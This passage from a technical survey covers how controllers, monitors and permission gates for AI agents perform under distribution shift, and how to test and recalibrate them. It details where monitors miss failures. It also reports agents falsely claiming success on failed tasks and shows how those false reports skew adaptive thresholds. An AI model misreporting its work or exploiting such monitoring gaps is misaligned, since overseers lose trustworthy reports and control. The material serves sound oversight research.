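The method also fails when new cases have no counterpart in the old data. If the shop has never sold furniture, *p*(*x*) is zero for a request about a sofa, and there is no old case to reweight. Suppose furniture makes up 20% of the new requests and the agent gets 6% of the others wrong. However much data the shop has about coffee machines, the overall error rate could be anything from 4.8%, if the agent gets every furniture request right, to 24.8%, if it gets every one wrong.

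### What the right to abstain restores

A controller that can hand over the furniture requests brings the error rate among the cases the agent handles back to 6%, but it lowers coverage.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general guarantee. Its algorithm receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, which may come from an adversary. It looks for rules that fit the old labels but give different answers on the new cases, and abstains where the answers differ. If the correct rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity, the algorithm makes few errors on the new cases and abstains on few cases of the old kind. However, it may abstain on most of the new ones.

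That would save the shop almost no time. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu and colleagues examine when their joint certificate for error rate and coverage is possible after a shift, assuming that no kind of case has become more than *B* times as common as before. They prove that if the shop knows only this limit, no procedure that avoids false certificates can reliably certify even a system that comfortably meets both targets. More data doesn't help, because when every request is slightly different, the old labels don't show how often the agent errs on the requests that have become more common.

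The practical procedure needs a stronger assumption. The shop sorts cases into groups in advance, such as returns and warranty claims in several price bands, and assumes that the mix within each group has stayed the same. The procedure estimates each group's weight from counts, adds a margin for errors in those estimates, and then tests the error rate on old labelled cases. Testing coverage requires only new, unlabelled requests, because the shop can count how many pass the threshold.

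Certifying higher coverage takes more labelled cases. If the error target can be met at up to 70% coverage, certifying 65% takes about four times as many labels as certifying 60%, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the distance from 70%.

In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 when it had the true weights and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. A plug-in method, which treats its estimates as exact, gave guarantees that failed in 662 settings. Liu and colleagues also calibrated a question-answering system on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied it to NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. The procedure issued no certificate, which was probably the right result, since a later diagnosis suggested that no threshold would have met both targets.

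### Certified thresholds on unfamiliar tasks

In their October study, *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed and colleagues measured how a certified threshold performs under new conditions without such a correction. They used two small open models that choose from a list of options, as a system for sorting customer messages would. They calibrated the models on four familiar tasks, including sorting news stories by topic, and for most methods added two unfamiliar tasks as practice.

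The next tests covered nine changed conditions. Three used new subject areas, two changed how often the outcomes occurred, and in one, half of the requests fitted none of the specific options. The other three reordered the options, reworded them or added a near-duplicate. Each model was trained three times, giving 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of 10% among the cases the model answered.

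| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over target | Average error | Coverage | Qwen3-4B: tests over target | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 55.8% |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 55.5% |
| Conformal sets with one option | 14 of 27 | 24.5% | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 12.1% | 73.8% |

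The learned score combines the highest probability with the entropy, the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. It was barely better at ranking errors than the highest probability alone. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.75 to 0.76 on the smaller model and 0.80 to 0.81 on the larger one, whichever of these scores the researchers used. The learned score's advantage came from how it worked with a threshold. A probability of 0.6 means something different in a list of two options than in a list of 77, and Saeed and colleagues suggest that the learned score does better because it accounts for the length of the list.

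The counts are a rough guide because the three training runs share the same test questions. The certificates also allowed a 10% chance of failure, so two or three failures in 27 would not be unusual even without a shift. The advantage depended on fine-tuning the model first. Without fine-tuning, the full SHIFT-JEV method, which adds more signals to the score, could not certify any threshold at the 10% target. Scoring by the highest probability still let the two models answer 24% and 53% of the shifted cases.

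With a 5% target, the full method never exceeded the permitted error rate, but only because it answered almost no cases (0% with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one).

The best results came from certifying one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the two practice tasks, then using the stricter one everywhere. This rule exceeded the 10% target in two or three of 27 tests, depending on the model and score. For the larger model with the full score, coverage fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. Saeed and colleagues noticed the rule only after analysing the results, so it needs confirmation on other shifts.

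In some conditions the ranking failed as well. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the smaller model's accuracy before fine-tuning was 18.4%, compared with 73.3% on the familiar tasks. Even after fine-tuning, 30% to 60% of its most confident decisions were wrong on this test and on another with 20 categories, so no threshold could have let the model handle many of these cases safely.

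Abstention also worked badly when the list left out the right option, which made every possible answer wrong. The certified learned score withheld only 36% of the smaller model's answers and 17% of the larger one's. Similarly, if store credit is the right remedy but a refund agent can't offer it, the agent might choose a full refund with high confidence.

### Changes that leave confidence untouched

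A change in the frequency of outcomes is hard to notice because each case still looks familiar. When Saeed and colleagues fed such cases to their detectors, those based on confidence or on distance from old inputs noticed almost none of the changes. A simpler test compares the model's recent decisions with their usual frequencies:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose the shop expects 15 full refunds, 15 replacement parts and 20 refusals in every 50 decisions, and the latest 50 contain 28, 10 and 12. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected count and adding the results gives 11.3 + 1.7 + 3.2 = 16.1. A total at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. In the experiments, this test detected 95% of complete shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. It raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of the unchanged streams,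 respectively. The test requires no labels, but it doesn't show whether the new decisions are wrong or more customers now deserve refunds.

Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm helped in most conditions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which the models made confident errors, the share of streams over the 10% target fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. But when half the requests fitted none of the specific options, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%. The stricter threshold cut its coverage there from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers safer.

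### A milder shift between similar tasks

Thresholds can still work after a smaller change. Goren and colleagues developed a method that makes uncertain claims vaguer instead of removing them. They set its thresholds using answers to questions about 38 subjects. For each claim in those answers, they found the lowest threshold at which the method would produce a true version, then chose the threshold that was high enough for the required share of claims. When they applied these thresholds to biographies, the error rates followed the targets less closely than on the original questions but still broadly matched them, especially at stricter targets.

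Both tasks ask for documented facts in running text, and the models stated their confidence in the same way, so the change is much smaller than moving from news topics to 77 kinds of banking message. The result is also an average over five models, so it could hide one that missed its target by a wide margin. A shop that adds toasters could reasonably start with its coffee machine threshold while it collects labels to check that threshold.

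Cascades of graders, as described earlier, also needed labelled examples from each new kind of work.

### Receivers whose accuracy drifts

A learned hand-over rule can fail even if the requests and the agent stay the same, because it relies on the receiver being as accurate as in the training data. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

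Under such drift, the optimal hand-over rule keeps the same form, but the expert's chance of being right depends on the time as well as the case. Mou and colleagues compared two ways of learning this rule with a standard rule that ignores time. The first has a separate hand-over output for each position in the expert's working session. The second is a recurrent network, which can follow patterns over time and also receives the outcome of the expert's last checked decision.

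The main test used sessions of 50 photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. The X-ray test used the pattern of fatigue over a radiologist's working week, and the tweet test used invented curves.

| Task and expert | Measure | Standard rule | One output per position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, annotator 454 | Accuracy | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
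| Photographs, annotator 1004 | Accuracy | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, annotator 54 | Accuracy | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | AUROC | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | AUROC | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Abusive tweets, steady decline | Accuracy | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Abusive tweets, warm-up then fatigue | Accuracy | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
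| Abusive tweets, improvement with practice | Accuracy | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The researchers also replayed 200 real answers from each of the three annotators. The recurrent network beat the standard rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. These gains are close to those in the simulation, although the smallest could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from learning the expert's usual pattern. When the expert followed the same pattern as in training, withholding all feedback about their recent decisions lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it added only 0.58 points when annotator 454's accuracy fell by 15 points. A shop could probably get much of the gain by giving its hand-over rule the time of day and the number of cases the supervisor has already reviewed.

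In these tests, the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on how far they were into the session, but real fatigue may affect difficult cases most. Mou and colleagues also amplified the drift in the X-ray test to make the methods easier to tell apart. A deployed rule that stops sending cases to a tired supervisor collects no evidence that the supervisor has recovered, so it should still send a few.

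In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that no single hand-over rule is enough when conditions change. Their two methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data, and use it to choose between hand-over policies. Both methods outperformed the leading existing ones in tests on fraud detection. Both also account for unequal error costs, scarce records of human decisions and limited staff time. A shop could apply this principle by using its learned rule for familiar requests and a simpler policy, such as always asking the supervisor, for unfamiliar ones.

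### Moving a monitor to another agent

Dubey fitted a telemetry monitor only to healthy runs, and its accuracy depends heavily on the agent's model. The monitor predicts each step from the earlier ones and adds up how far the actual steps depart from the predictions. Dubey tuned it on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. The AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than guessing, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the Llama agent's healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

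Moving a threshold can't change an AUROC, so under the original calibration the monitor's scores must also have stopped reliably ranking failures above healthy runs. The monitor judged each step by what was normal for the Qwen agent. If the new model usually writes longer messages, for example, ordinary steps look unusual and real failures no longer stand out. Recalibration replaces the old baseline using at least 15 healthy runs by the new agent. It takes 1.7 seconds of computing and requires no examples of failure.

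Dubey also applied the monitor to 1,882 runs from the collection behind *AgentForesight*, which other researchers had built with other agents. The AUROC was 0.745, so the ranking largely held. But at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures. Most of the failures ended within three steps of the first error, too soon for the accumulated evidence to reach the threshold. Among the 53 failures with at least nine steps left, the monitor detected 50.9%. On a different collection of safe and unsafe runs, it had an AUROC of 0.779 and detected 31.1% of the unsafe ones. It detected about half of the cases where an agent used excessive privileges, but only 3.8% of the cases where an agent gave inaccurate information.

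Failures that arise naturally can also differ from injected ones. In 30 runs at a high temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, agents failed 11 times without any injected fault. Monitors that had not been recalibrated caught only one of three invented figures and ranked failures no better than chance. After recalibration at the same temperature, 36% of healthy runs still triggered false alarms.

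### Where the monitor and the judge fail

Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and the telemetry monitor missed different failures in the earlier comparison, but that comparison used only one set of runs. Across nine sets, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, 5% to 50% of cases in which a tool returned malformed results, and at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. A team can't assume that, with its own tools, the judge and the monitor will each catch the failures the other misses.

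Dubey's simulations of a monitor combined with a judge show why it matters to measure the judge's error rates rather than assume them. The monitor called the judge only when it had enough evidence of trouble. When Dubey assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms on 2% of healthy cases, the combination caught 82% as many failures as a judge that checked every step. With the real judge's rates of 55% and 5%, it caught only 43% as many, though it still needed just 6% of the judge calls.

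### Checks and repairs that carry over

Deterministic checks performed better with a new model. Dubey's check on totals doesn't depend on how a particular model usually behaves. The table compares it with the monitor on the same runs.

| Runs | Check: failures caught | Check: false alarms | Monitor: failures caught | Monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 60% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 |
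| High temperature | 65% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

Adding the check on required calls raised the share of failures caught to 96% at both temperatures. Dubey then applied the checks, unchanged, to the Llama agent. They caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms, although only ten healthy runs remained to test this. The checks also caught all 26 answers with invented figures in a set of runs designed to provoke them. Code could recompute the totals in these tasks. In a shop, such a check would fail if the correct calculation changed and nobody updated the code, for instance after the shop introduced a restocking fee.

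The checks also made repairs possible. Across 120 runs, they flagged 55 that were wrong and none that were right. Dubey restarted each flagged run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Wrong runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| Advice to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The detailed finding, often with the correct total | 36% |
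| The name of the failed check, without any values | 45% |

Naming the failed check recovered 25 runs and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Some of this gain came from the second attempt itself, since 16% of the wrong runs recovered without any advice. Only the result for naming the check remained significant after Dubey corrected for comparing several kinds of advice. Surprisingly, giving the agent the correct total didn't help more, and the experiment doesn't show why.

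Retrying is less useful when a tool has changed or broken. In a smaller live test with injected faults, retrying fixed four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but when the tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. The controller could still save time by ending the run, and it stopped agents caught in loops after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Robots in altered scenes

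Research on robots provides evidence on how probes perform when conditions change. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe on the runs with covered camera images to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs of this kind, the probe's AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a signal based on how much the robot's proposed actions varied after small changes to the image. When they shifted the image instead of covering it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. A new threshold can't repair this drop, because the probe ranks the steps less accurately. The 0.972 may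 also be too favourable, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

The scores also triggered frequent warnings despite their strong ranking. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that only 5% of scores from undisturbed runs exceeded it, but there were still 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed 43% of the time without disturbance. Even so, a robot that paused for a person at each warning would stop more than three times per task on average.

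*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare a similar probe for changed conditions. An existing method, SAFE, trains a probe on a robot's past runs and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for each moment of a task. SAFECAST adds runs with distracting objects, rearranged scenes or reworded instructions to the data for training the probe, for setting the threshold, or for both. The table gives F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over nine threshold settings.

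| Test | Flag every run | SAFE | Altered runs in training only | Altered runs in threshold-setting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π₀ | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π₀ | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π₀-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Altered runs helped in all four tests, and judged by F1 they helped more in training than in setting the threshold. But on the real robot with the π₀ model, flagging every run as a failure would have scored an F1 of 0.73, well above any version of the probe. About 58% of those runs failed, so flagging them all scores well despite being useless in practice. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under the curve, but their calculation gives a score of 0 for flagging every run, so their figure isn't comparable with the AUROCs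 elsewhere.

The shop can reuse the method more easily than the numbers. Before launching a monitor, it could rerun past requests with reworded messages, missing receipts and unfamiliar products, and include those runs in the data it uses to fit the signal and set the threshold.

### Results by family

| Family | What changed | What broke | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Tasks and lists of options (Saeed and colleagues) | Mainly the threshold; also the ranking on tasks with many categories | A score that includes the number of options; the stricter of two certified thresholds |
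| Selective prediction | Questions on many subjects replaced by biographies (Goren and colleagues) | The match between target and actual error, moderately | Calibrating on a similar task |
| Selective prediction | The mix of inputs (Liu and colleagues) | The certificate for error rate and coverage | Reweighting by group, or issuing no certificate |
| Learning to defer | The expert's accuracy during a session (Mou and colleagues) | The comparison between model and expert | Knowing the expert's usual pattern; feedback when the pattern changes |
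| Learning to defer | Conditions in fraud detection (Pearson and colleagues) | Reliance on a single hand-over rule | Choosing the policy according to uncertainty |
| Cascade | The kind of work | The threshold for escalation | Labelled examples from the new work |
| Watchdog using telemetry | The agent's model (Dubey) | Ranking and threshold | Recalibration on healthy runs by the new agent |
| Watchdog using telemetry | Another project's agents and tasks (Dubey) | Detection at the chosen threshold; the ranking largely held | More steps between the first error and the end of the run |
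| Watchdog using deterministic checks | The agent's model (Dubey) | Nothing in 120 runs | Comparing answers directly with tool results |
| Watchdog using a probe | The robot's camera image (Mahato and Ren) | The ranking | No remedy tested |
| Watchdog using a probe | Objects, scenes and instructions (Rajaprakash and colleagues) | Failure detection overall | Altered runs in training and threshold-setting |
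| Permission gate | Vaguer requests in AmPermBench | The separation of authorised from unauthorised actions | Stating the limits explicitly |

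## Testing the controller and keeping it valid in use

Researchers found those failures by testing controllers on new cases with known outcomes. A shop needs a similar test before launch, and a way to notice later when the test's results no longer hold. The 50-request pilot is too small to measure the error rates of a good controller.

### A test in five steps

1. Choose the baselines: no controller, random stops at the controller's rate, and a person reviewing every action.
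2. Keep all runs of a task together, and test on tasks and an agent model that played no part in tuning.
3. Set each signal's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, then compare how many failures each signal catches and how early.
4. Count completed tasks, harm, cost and the supervisor's time as well as alarms.
5. Report an interval for every figure, treating tasks rather than runs or steps as the independent cases.

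Random stops are a useful baseline because any controller that withholds answers also withholds some wrong ones. If an agent is wrong on 30% of tasks, withholding a random third of its answers cuts wrong answers to 20% of tasks. Simple rules can also do about as well as a trained controller. When Vasudev and colleagues allowed interventions at any point after step 5 but not before, the agent solved 53% of questions, compared with 54% for their trained critic at its best threshold. For the manual baseline, the shop should test its own supervisor working at a normal pace, since people in the earlier experiments refused anywhere from 13.6% to 59.6% of bad actions.

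*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests controllers that decide whether an agent may declare a task complete. Its main measure is how often the agent declares completion when something is still wrong. A useless rule that never lets the agent finish would score a perfect zero, so the paper also counts the runs in which a controller doesn't let the agent finish even though nothing is wrong.

The answer key can also affect whether a controller appears to work. The rule-based check in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* looked useful when crude text matching graded the answers. It reduced wrong answers to 32.8% of tasks, while random withholding would have reduced them only to 37.1%. This advantage disappeared when a program recomputed the right answers from the tools. The benchmark's stored solutions contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks, so a team should check a sample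 of its own answer key before trusting it.

Splitting by task stops a monitor from scoring well just by recognising difficult tasks. A monitor can also score well just by tracking running time. In simulation, for example, failing robots often keep trying until the time limit. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, calculate that on one set of tasks, elapsed time alone would catch every failure, with false alarms on 10.1% of successes. They therefore compare runs of the same task only up to the length of its shortest run, which reduces the AUROC of elapsed time to 0.5, no better than chance. If the refund agent's failed conversations are usually long, the shop should compare scores at the same step.

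Measures of how early an alarm comes need similar care. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* averages the delay only over the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches one failure in ten, very early, can look faster than one that catches all ten. *REAP*, a study of robot monitors by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), instead counts a missed failure as if the alarm came at the end of the run. In one of the study's tests, the method with the earliest alarms raised them 16% of the way through failed runs on average. But that method's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, was 53%, barely better than guessing. This happened even though Liu and colleagues had set all thresholds on successful runs with the same target rates, so the shop also has to check the actual false-alarm rates on the test cases.

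A controller that detects problems well can still produce poor results. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched the safety settings of coding agents on and off in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. Two restrictive settings cut harmful outcomes to under 1% of trials but lowered task completion by 24.5 and 34.0 percentage points. A list of forbidden commands reduced harm without this loss.

Treating related test cases as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. The 288 faulty cases in *When May an Agent Stop?* come from 36 tasks with eight faults each. To compute an interval, the paper repeatedly draws 36 tasks at random, with replacement, and keeps all eight faults of each. If a task's eight faults always had the same outcome, treating them as independent would make the interval almost three times too narrow.

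Testing many kinds of action also produces chance findings. Sawarni and colleagues estimated the effect of reviewing each of 49 groups of tool calls in a simulated phone. Reviewing calls that construct a timestamp raised the task score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). But even if review had no effect on any group, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The shop should retest a promising result like this on new cases before acting on it.

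### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a gate has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the figures Anthropic measured for auto mode, and 1 in 1,000 of 10,000 actions is dangerous. The gate blocks about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8 of its 48 blocks are correct. In general,

share of blocks that are correct = *πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

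where *π* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* is the share of those that the gate catches and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |

A supervisor who reviews these blocks will mostly find harmless actions, which encourages them to approve out of habit. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the blocks to be correct.

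If a controller wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about one in three over 100 harmless actions and about 55% (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) over 200. If the errors cluster in certain kinds of work, false blocks affect fewer tasks but occur several times in each.

Ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions to measure how often the controller misses them. To estimate a miss rate near 17% to within 5 points, the shop needs about 217 dangerous actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, that takes about 217,000 actions of ordinary work. It is more practical to measure three things separately: misses on a collection of real and planted cases, false alarms on ordinary work, and how often dangerous actions occur. Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones.

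### What nobody sees after an intervention

When a controller blocks an action or hands over a task, nobody sees what the agent would have done, so the operator lacks the evidence to tell whether the controller steps in too often.

One way to test a new gate is to replay past runs in a sandbox. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine in *AGENT-RISK* what logs from a gate that lets every action through can show about a stricter gate. If the stricter gate would have acted the same way throughout a run, the logged outcome still applies. If it would have ended the run early, the log shows the harm up to that point, but only if it records when the harm happened. In their bash (command-line) tests, leaving out this timing raised the upper bound on the harm rate from 6.4% to 15.9%. If the stricter gate would have refused an action and let the agent try again, the log can't show what would have happened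 next.

For this last case, they saved the state of the sandbox before risky steps and repeated only the runs the new gate would have blocked. Harm here means breaking a sandbox rule.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one block | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rates consistent with the log | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate after reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

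With a limit of 25%, the log alone wasn't enough to decide whether to approve either gate, but the reruns led to the same decisions as the live test. Given the log, the reruns needed half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach those decisions.

Several biases remain in replay. The reruns slightly underestimated live harm. A new agent model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old logs were no evidence of how it would behave. Telling the agent about the gate also made it abandon more runs than replay had predicted. For the refund agent, a simulated customer may also react differently from a real one.

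How a replay ends can also decide the result. *Agents' Last Doubt* forced one of several actions at a saved point and then let the agent continue for a fixed number of turns. The benchmark gave zero to any run that had not finished by then, and handing off was the only action that always finished in time. Controllers trained on these scores chose the same action in all 6,771 test decisions. A fair comparison starts every option from the same saved state, as *BLINDSPOT* (2026) does, and lets each run to its natural end.

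Random audits check the actions that the controller approved. If the agent settles 830 refunds alone and gets 20 wrong, checking a random 200 would turn up about five errors. Audits are much less useful for rare dangers. The gate in the example above misses about two dangerous actions among some 9,950 approved ones, so an audit of 500 would probably find neither. Even if an audit of that size found no dangerous actions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about 60 misses. The shop can audit more cases close to the threshold, as long as it weights each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Auditors can also make mistakes, and their audits don't cover blocked actions. To learn about those, the shop could let through a random few when the sums are small, but the results may not apply to large refunds.

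In shadow running, the controller judges live work and records its decisions without acting on them. The shop can then see how the runs that the controller would have stopped turn out, and count false alarms and misses. But it learns nothing about how the agent or the supervisor would respond to an intervention. Existing payment limits also have to stay on, so the shop doesn't learn the outcomes of the most dangerous actions.

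### When to recalibrate

The shop should recalibrate before it releases a new agent model, adds or changes a tool, or changes its returns policy. Dubey's tests showed that a monitor can become almost useless with a new model.

A change in the escalation rate is a warning sign that can be detected without labels. If the controller normally hands over 17% of requests, 500 requests should produce about 85 hand-offs, and the number would rarely fall outside 68 to 102 by chance. A week with 115 hand-offs from 500 requests is a reason to label a fresh sample. The controller can get worse even if the rate stays steady, because a fall in correct alarms can offset a rise in false ones. The test of decision frequencies described earlier can detect some of these changes.

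An update can also make a model worse. Saeed and colleagues therefore accept a retrained model only if it does significantly better on new cases it was not trained on and loses no more than 5 points of accuracy on old ones. This method ended with higher accuracy than the alternatives on their smaller model, but 0.4 to 1.4 points lower on the larger one because the test was too strict.

Frequent recertification raises the chance of issuing a wrong certificate. If the shop issues a new certificate every month and each has up to a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in a year is up to 72%, assuming independent samples. To keep the yearly chance below 10%, the shop can limit the chance for each certificate to about 0.8%, but that takes more labelled cases.

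### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts a threshold continuously instead. Jadhav and colleagues use a version that changes the threshold only after successful runs, because an alarm can be false only in those:

new *τ* = *τ* + *η*(*A* − *α*)

Here *A* is 1 if the run raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the target false-alarm rate, and *η* is the step size. With *α* at 0.1 and *η* at 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one in ten successful runs raises an alarm, which is the 10% target.

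The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. After *N* successes with *F* false alarms, the threshold has moved by *η*(*F* − *αN*) in total. Risk scores lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold can't move by more than 1 + *η*. Dividing by *ηN* gives

|*F*/*N* − *α*| ≤ (1 + *η*)/(*ηN*)

With *η* at 0.05, the right-hand side is 21/*N*. After 1,000 successes, the false-alarm rate is within 2.1 percentage points of the target, however conditions have changed. After only 100, the bound is 21 points, which is too loose to be much use.

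The guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate over time. In simulation, the rate was 8.2% to 8.9% overall, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any failures, since random scores would satisfy it too. Updating after every run, including failures, worked badly. On one set of tasks, it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, but the share of failures caught fell from 94.1% to 29.4%.

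### A monitor that learns after every run

Streaming Failure Forecasting, the method that Jadhav and colleagues introduced in November 2026, updates the signal as well as the threshold. The monitor is a small neural network that takes the internal activations of a robot's control model and estimates, at each decision, whether the run will fail. After deployment, its hidden layers stay fixed. Only the weights of the last layer, *θ*, change after each run *e*, to minimise

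Σₖ (*ρ*ᵉ⁻ᵏ/*n*ₖ) Σ (*y*ₖ − *θ*·*z*)² + *a*‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖²

plus a tiny stabilising term. The outer sum covers all runs *k* up to *e*, and the inner one covers the *n*ₖ decisions in a run. The hidden layers' output at a decision is *z*, and *y*ₖ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Dividing by *n*ₖ gives long and short runs equal weight, and *ρ*, set at 0.999, slowly discounts old runs. The last term keeps the weights close to their original values, *θ*₀, while there are few outcomes.

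In simulation, the monitor began with 200 runs under normal conditions, then went through blocks of 60 runs with changes such as dimmer light, a moved camera or worn gripper fingers. The test on real robots replayed 434 recorded runs of four control models. The monitor first learned from 10 runs of one task, with five more used to set the threshold. Then the task or the version of the control model changed without warning. The table compares the monitor's AUROC after the changes with that of the same monitor without updates.

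| Test | Frozen | Updated | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks (main test) | 0.707 | 0.736 | +0.030 (−0.0004 to 0.063) |
| Ten tasks in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 | +0.050 (0.017 to 0.081) |
| Seven other kinds of change | 0.781 | 0.802 | +0.021 (0.005 to 0.037) |
| New starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.752 | +0.033 (0.011 to 0.056) |
| Another version of the control model | 0.663 | 0.656 | −0.008 (−0.028 to 0.010) |
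| Recorded runs on real robots | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.121 (0.077 to 0.162) |

The gain on real robots took time to appear. In the first ten runs after a switch, both monitors had an AUROC of 0.53, but in runs 21 to 30 the updated one reached 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Refitting the monitor from scratch exactly at the switch gave only 0.613 overall, so the old data were still useful. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the updated monitor did worse than the frozen one, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.62.

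An update takes a few milliseconds to compute, and the monitor doesn't need to store past runs. But even 0.656 is a weak signal, and five runs were too few to set a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate on the real robots. Alarms in the main tests never stopped a run, so the monitor received every outcome. In a further simulation, where alarms stopped about half of the flagged runs, the missing outcomes made little difference, but a controller that stops every flagged run would lose many more outcomes.

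### Whether software agents can supply the labels

The method needs each run to be labeled a success or failure soon after it ends. Jadhav and colleagues tested the method with imperfect labels for the last layer. On the real-robot data, removing half of the labels lowered the AUROC by 0.060, about half of the method's gain. Reversing a fifth of them lowered it by 0.036, and delaying all of them by five runs lowered it by 0.021. Most of these drops were smaller in simulation.

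Some software agents can meet this need. Tests can check a code repair within minutes, and a payment ledger shows immediately whether a refund went out. But the company may not learn whether the customer deserved the refund until weeks later, when the returned machine arrives or a bank reports fraud.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking whether the task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success on 3% of the telecom support tasks they failed, but on 45% to 48% of failed customer-service tasks where only the agent could use tools. Language-model judges detected these false claims poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.65. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, which is good enough to choose cases for a person to check but not to label every run.

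False success reports are also more harmful than the random label errors in the robot test, because they always count failures as successes. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail, the agent reports half of those failures as successes, and the monitor correctly raises an alarm on all 20. The system then counts 90 successes, 10 of them with alarms, for an apparent false-alarm rate of 11%. With a 10% target, the threshold will rise even though the monitor has raised no false alarms, and the monitor will start to miss real failures.

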